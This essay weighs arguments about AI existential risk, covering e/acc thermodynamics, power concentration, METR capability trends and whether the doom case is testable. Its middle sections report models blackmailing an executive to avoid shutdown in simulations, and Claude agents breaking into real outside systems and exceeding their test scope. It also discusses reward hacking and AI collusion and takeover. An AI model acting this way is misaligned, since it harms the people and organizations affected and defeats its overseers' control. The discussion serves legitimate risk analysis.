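Verdon and an anonymous co-founder who posts as Bayeslord offered a deeper reason for optimism in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In their account, all life does this, but intelligent life does it better, and markets and civilizations better still. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

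The physics behind this is real. It begins with a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while some outside force drives it. If a process produces an amount of entropy Δ*S*, then

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. "Reverse" means the same process run backward, with every velocity flipped. A process that produces entropy of only 10*k* is already about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball with one joule of energy that rolls to a stop at room temperature produces about 2.4 × 10²⁰ *k*. For the film to run backward, the atoms of the cloth would have to return their heat to the ball as one coordinated push, and that will never happen.

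The physicist Jeremy England extended the relation to compare two different outcomes from the same starting point. He called the resulting idea dissipative adaptation, where dissipation means turning useful energy into waste heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique that accepts England's mathematics, explains that an outcome is likelier, other things being equal, if:

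- it is closer to thermal equilibrium;
- the system can more easily revert from it to the starting point;
- the system dissipates more energy on the way to it, on average;
- that dissipation varies less from one path to another.

E/acc relies on the third condition and says little about the others. The critique uses the example of a tree and its soil behind a barrier that only radiation can cross. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it strikes leaves or bare ground, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage, and the tree eventually dies and rots. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does but has no life. To predict which planet will have life, a scientist would have to study the chemistry, with or without the equation.

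Even if physics favored civilizations that use a great deal of energy, it would not favor human ones in particular. Machines that killed everyone and covered the planet in solar panels would capture plenty of free energy. Extinction is an irreversible process that produces entropy, so Crooks's relation implies only that it would not undo itself. The e/acc notes openly express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection favors AIs over humans, which makes the same evolutionary picture a reason for alarm.

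Lex Fridman put that objection to Verdon in late 2023. In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon replies that the market selects for AIs that are useful to people, much as people bred wolves into dogs. But dog breeders remained smarter than their dogs and could see which ones bit. Customers can select only for behavior they observe and understand. Verdon also relies on legal liability to make companies careful, which works only for accidents that leave someone alive and able to sue.

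A second gap lies between what physics favors and what is good. High infant mortality was natural for most of human history, and people were right to fight it. Also, according to the critique, someone who falls out of an airplane doesn't choose whether to obey gravity. If growth were a law like gravity, it would not need a movement to promote it, and if people can choose against growth, they need a reason to choose it.

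Verdon tried to supply one in July 2026, in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He said that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether a creature will persist, and that captured energy is a better measure of progress because physicists can measure it. But physicists can also measure the energy of a forest fire, and being measurable isn't a reason to maximize something. Verdon doesn't want humans to disappear, and he expects augmented people and independent machines to coexist. But he is "at peace" with all of these paths, including one that leaves no humans, which many people would not accept.

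### Who would hold the power

Verdon's political argument does not depend on this physics. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and control everyone else. He told Fridman that he feared an AI cartel with government backing, and he pointed to the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when a few directors almost brought down OpenAI. Quantum engineers protect information by spreading it out so that no single fault can destroy it, and he wants to spread control of AI for the same reason.

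By 2026 he wanted everyone to own a personal AI, with a right to computing power modeled on the Second Amendment. He now accepts that some central control is useful, but he still thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand the technology. With Hsu he also argued that a ban on building AI would have to cover the whole world, down to the person with a computer in a basement, because any country that kept building would win. Whoever enforced the ban would have enormous power, and such positions attract people who want power.

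This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's treaty, because a government that could find every illegal chip could find many other things too. But deciding whether that danger is worse than uncontrolled AI still requires estimating the chance that such an AI kills everyone. People can also fear concentrated power without wanting to develop AI as fast as possible. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the fear but wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular. In April 2026, he debated Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer AI, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

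Racing can also concentrate power. Fridman asked what would happen if one company leapt ahead and dominated the market. Verdon doubted this would happen because he expects exponential growth, not "hyperbolic" growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The distinction is sound, but exponential growth does not close the gap between developers. If capability doubles every six months, a developer with a one-year lead is always four times as capable as its rival. In the Manifold interview, Verdon complained that OpenAI and xAI had nothing comparable to Anthropic's Mythos model, and he wanted people to join the laboratories that were behind.

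### Would rival AIs protect people?

If the gap stays small and there are many powerful AIs, Verdon expects them to hold one another in check. Yudkowsky expects them to reach a bargain that leaves humans out, and he bases this on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. Betraying earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. But programs that could read each other's code might follow the rule "cooperate only if I can prove that you will cooperate with me", and two programs with this rule can get 3 each. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could make similar deals, or jointly build a system they all trust. Humans could not join, because nobody can inspect a human brain to prove that its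 owner will keep a promise.

Yudkowsky debated the risks of AI superintelligence in August 2023 with George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. Dwarkesh Patel moderated. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), Hotz thought a sudden explosion of capability unlikely, and Yudkowsky answered that a gradual advance could be fatal too. Hotz also doubted that AIs could escape the prisoner's dilemma and expected them to fight one another. The two men did not settle their disagreement. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that debates like this one never isolate the point in dispute.

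Hotz's doubt is mathematically reasonable, because an AI can show a rival one program and secretly run another, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require perfect proofs, since rivals can make deals despite distrusting one another. The European powers did so in the 1880s, when they divided most of Africa among themselves without consulting the Africans. And if the AIs did fight, people could easily die in the war.

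Adam D'Angelo, the co-founder of Quora, made a better objection to Yudkowsky on Twitter. Prosecutors and defense lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Lawyers don't want to exterminate everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed, and replied that building even one AI with that attitude is the alignment problem. I think that reply also answers Verdon. Spreading AI widely is a real protection against tyrants if each AI reliably serves its owner, but if the AIs serve nobody, it only adds more parties to the bargain.

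### Whether talk of doom brings it about

Verdon also complains that doomers help to cause what they fear. He calls this "hyperstition", meaning a belief that makes itself true. He told Hsu that people obsessed with dangerous viruses end up making one that leaks from a laboratory, just as a driver steers toward whatever he is looking at. He thinks the doomers' vivid picture of human-level AI persuaded the founders of AI companies that it would be an enormously valuable product.

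That last part has some support, since Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI. This is evidence that Yudkowsky's campaign was unwise, but not that his forecast is wrong. Verdon's advice to stop thinking about doom is much weaker, and he undercuts it later in the same interview when he imagines a stagnant civilization that persuades itself asteroids are not a problem and is then wiped out by one.

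He is also inconsistent about forecasting. He told Fridman that nobody can estimate the probability of doom, because the world is chaotic and small uncertainties grow exponentially. But he had also told him that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically". If chaos makes the probability of doom impossible to estimate, it also casts doubt on his prediction that the future will be better.

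Verdon's view of machine motives is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's. He said in 2026 that current AIs have little or no interest in their own survival, because they start up, work from a few notes and shut down. If that changes, he thinks they may start wanting to survive, and a human movement that wants to unplug them could then provoke a war. Yudkowsky predicts the same conflict, but Verdon blames it on the movement.

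## The points on which they part and the evidence on each

### Do AI systems pursue ends nobody asked for?

Researchers had already tested something close to Verdon's claim that current AIs have little interest in their own survival. Andreessen would expect no such interest from any machine, since he thinks code has no goals. LeCun would expect it only where a designer had put it in. Yudkowsky expects a capable system to resist shutdown even if nobody intends it to.

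In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers to work in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, a model managed the company's email and had a harmless assigned goal, such as making American industry more competitive. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

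Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, which counts against LeCun and Andreessen's view. But the researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown. They had also put evidence of an affair in the same inbox as the shutdown notice, and a model trained on many thrillers might simply have continued the plot. Claude Opus 4's results partly test this explanation. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that this was a test. So the obvious artificiality of the setting probably doesn't explain the blackmail, but it does prevent the percentages from being used to estimate how often a model would do this in a real office. Anthropic followed up in July 2026 with four more kinds of failure, including agents that covertly changed code and agents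 that helped users commit fraud, but these too were simulations.

By then there had been real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations during hacking exercises. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, as is standard in such tests.

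LeCun blames the people who set up tests like these. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said of that year's incidents, which also included OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun called the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain the agents) leaky and the incidents "totally preventable".

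He has a good case on security. Anthropic concedes a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and it had set no limits on where the models could look for data. Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the models seemed to stay focused on their assigned exercise and not on goals of their own. One model stopped its attack when it recognized that it had entered an account unconnected with the exercise.

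But nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly, which it called misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because LeCun is talking about the goals the agents pursued, while Anthropic is objecting to how they pursued them. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, and the incidents fit a mild form of it, since the agents took access nobody had granted to help with the task. They did not try to keep that access for later use or to prevent their own shutdown, which is the behavior Yudkowsky fears.

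Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that a leaky sandbox also can't explain, because testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. A fair objection is that such behavior is most likely in a hacking test with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic says the harm was minimal.

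After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. This is weaker evidence that serious misconduct is rare than the size of the search suggests, because the first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a model without access cannot attack a real company. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, so the result also depends on how well Claude recognizes its own misconduct.

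### Are LLMs a dead end?

LeCun has long predicted that training on text will not produce human-level intelligence. In January 2022 he gave Lex Fridman the example that when you push a table, the object on it moves too. He believed no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. The evidence also goes against his argument that errors accumulate over a long answer, since models now complete work that takes thousands of correct steps.

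METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of this. It gives software tasks to skilled people, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

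where *t* is the time a human expert needs and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours. The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

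The best AI model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought this was far too low, because METR had just estimated 12 hours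 for a new model, with a range from 5.3 to 66. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

Mathematics is a harder test of LeCun's view, because a new theorem isn't in the training text. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

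LeCun has made a partial concession. In Seoul on October 12, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean news site iNews24). These are large exceptions, and software matters especially to Yudkowsky's argument because AI that can write and test code can help build better AI.

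LeCun still thinks AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. He wants systems that perceive their surroundings and predict what will happen next, so that a robot can do things nobody trained it to do. METR's results don't bear on this, because its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR likens them to work given to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

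It helps LeCun's case that a computer can often check answers in mathematics and software, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct answers during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

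Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the METR figures from a different index of capability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace, so if AI improves at the same rate on real work, the gap amounts only to a delay of about that length. Naam argues that AI improves much more slowly on real work, and that the gap is growing.

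None of this shows that LLMs will reach superintelligence, but LeCun's argument for safety requires that they stop well short of it. In Seoul he gave a second reason not to worry, which is that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Fridman in 2024 that LLMs are not controllable.

### Will change be gradual enough to give warning?

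LeCun also said in Seoul that AI evolves gradually in many fields at once, so no superpowered AI can suddenly appear and rule humanity. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports a May interview in which he had gone further and denied that AI differs in kind from earlier technological revolutions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hard takeoff, in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, is fairly likely.

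METR's trend is very fast but not a hard takeoff. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years. But it would grow by less than 5% in any one week, so a jump from human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks would be a sharp break from the trend.

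The trend can't rule out such a break, because it describes a period when people still did most of the research. It has also steepened: Cotra gives a doubling time of a little over six months for 2019 to 2025, nearly twice the current one. And equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, so ability can grow unevenly even when task length grows smoothly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

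A hard takeoff would require AI to speed up its own improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

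Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion afterward. An explosion needs a loop with three links:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. That work speeds up research as a whole, even if the supply of computing power for experiments stays the same.
3. Faster research produces more capable AI.

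Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he did before. He is less sure of the second, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and he thinks the third is only a little stronger. He stresses that even without an explosion, full automation would make progress two or three times faster, and says people "can't handle that" either.

A small change in the loop greatly changes the outcome. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, growth stays exponential indefinitely. If each doubling takes only 80% as long as the one before, the times are 3.6, 2.9, 2.3 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 18 months in total. Physical limits would stop this before then, but the last part of the growth would look like a hard takeoff. After two or three doublings, the two cases would be very hard to tell apart using measurements as noisy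 as METR's.

Even steady growth may not leave enough time to act on a warning. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are optimistic that it will. They founded Mechanize, and critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They compare future AIs with Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in this middle range, where developers can see and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

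The 2026 incidents tested that process on a small scale, with mixed results. Anthropic found the break-ins, disclosed them and changed its practices, and AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its hacking tests. But Anthropic didn't find the earliest of the four break-ins, which happened in January, until August, because its first search had missed a batch of transcripts. At METR's pace, time horizons nearly quadruple in seven months, and by the time Anthropic learned what one model had done, it was already running much more capable ones. This was also an easy case, because the model hid nothing.

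### Is the doom case testable?

Andreessen asked in 2023 what would falsify the doom case, and Barnett and colleagues developed that question into a detailed argument against the 2025 book. They ask for a theory of machine learning that also makes predictions about existing systems, and they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a rogue superintelligence as evidence. They found that the book's chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about a fictional AI company, but almost no experiments.

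The book's online supplement lists six kinds of evidence, including blackmail by Claude, an antisemitic outburst by the chatbot Grok and excessive flattery by ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of "alien drives" would predict these behaviors. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, bigotry and flattery are all human behaviors, so a theory of "human drives" explains them better. They add that such behavior is rare. This is a good reply to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest because, as one commenter on the essay pointed out, a single human with superhuman power would be dangerous too. Another commenter objected that the danger of a superpowered human is no longer the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make.

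Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness tells people little about its motives, because developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument, saying that it explains away good behavior and that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be a poisoner.

If an AI with hidden aims would act just as friendly in everyday use as one without them, friendly conversations don't change the odds that it has them, and the two sides disagree about those odds. Barnett and colleagues start from low odds, as anyone would with a coworker. Yudkowsky and Soares start from high odds, because they think most of the goals that could produce friendly behavior would be disastrous in a superintelligence. Neither side got its starting odds by examining AIs. Better evidence comes from situations in which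 a hidden aim would lead to different behavior. The absence of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is weak evidence against hidden aims in present models, and the blackmail experiments are weak evidence for them.

Defenders of the doom case reply that an argument can be sound before anyone has observed its conclusion. One commenter wrote that if the nature of a future system implies certain risks, it is silly to answer that nobody has seen them yet. The point is right, and it also applies to forecasts of nuclear war. But tests have confirmed much of the physics behind those forecasts, while the premises about AI have been tested much less.

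The number of premises matters too. Suppose someone grants that intelligence and goals are independent, and gives each of the other four premises a 90% chance of being true. If those four are statistically independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.9⁴, about 66%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 99% each it is 96%. The probability is higher if the truth of one premise makes the others more likely. A structural argument with fairly plausible premises can therefore justify serious alarm, but Yudkowsky's near-certainty requires premises that are nearly certain.

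Of Yudkowsky's premises, Barnett and colleagues attack the one about training most directly. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for". A commenter replied that developers have less control than this implies, because they adjust the connections using a simple score and a standard update rule, both of which could easily fit into DNA. The analogy with evolution is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it, but adjusting every connection to improve a crude score can still fail to produce what the developers wanted.

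Researchers saw that happen long before LLMs. Another commenter cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding toward a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argues that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, since the field already knew about them. That is a fair point about his forecasting record, but it also means that part of his theory has had evidence behind it for decades.

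Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep fixing problems as AIs grow more powerful, while Yudkowsky expects fixes that worked on weak systems to fail once a system has new options. Developers can run a better test of this disagreement with each new generation, by checking whether corrections made in one model still hold in a more capable successor, in situations that neither model was trained on.
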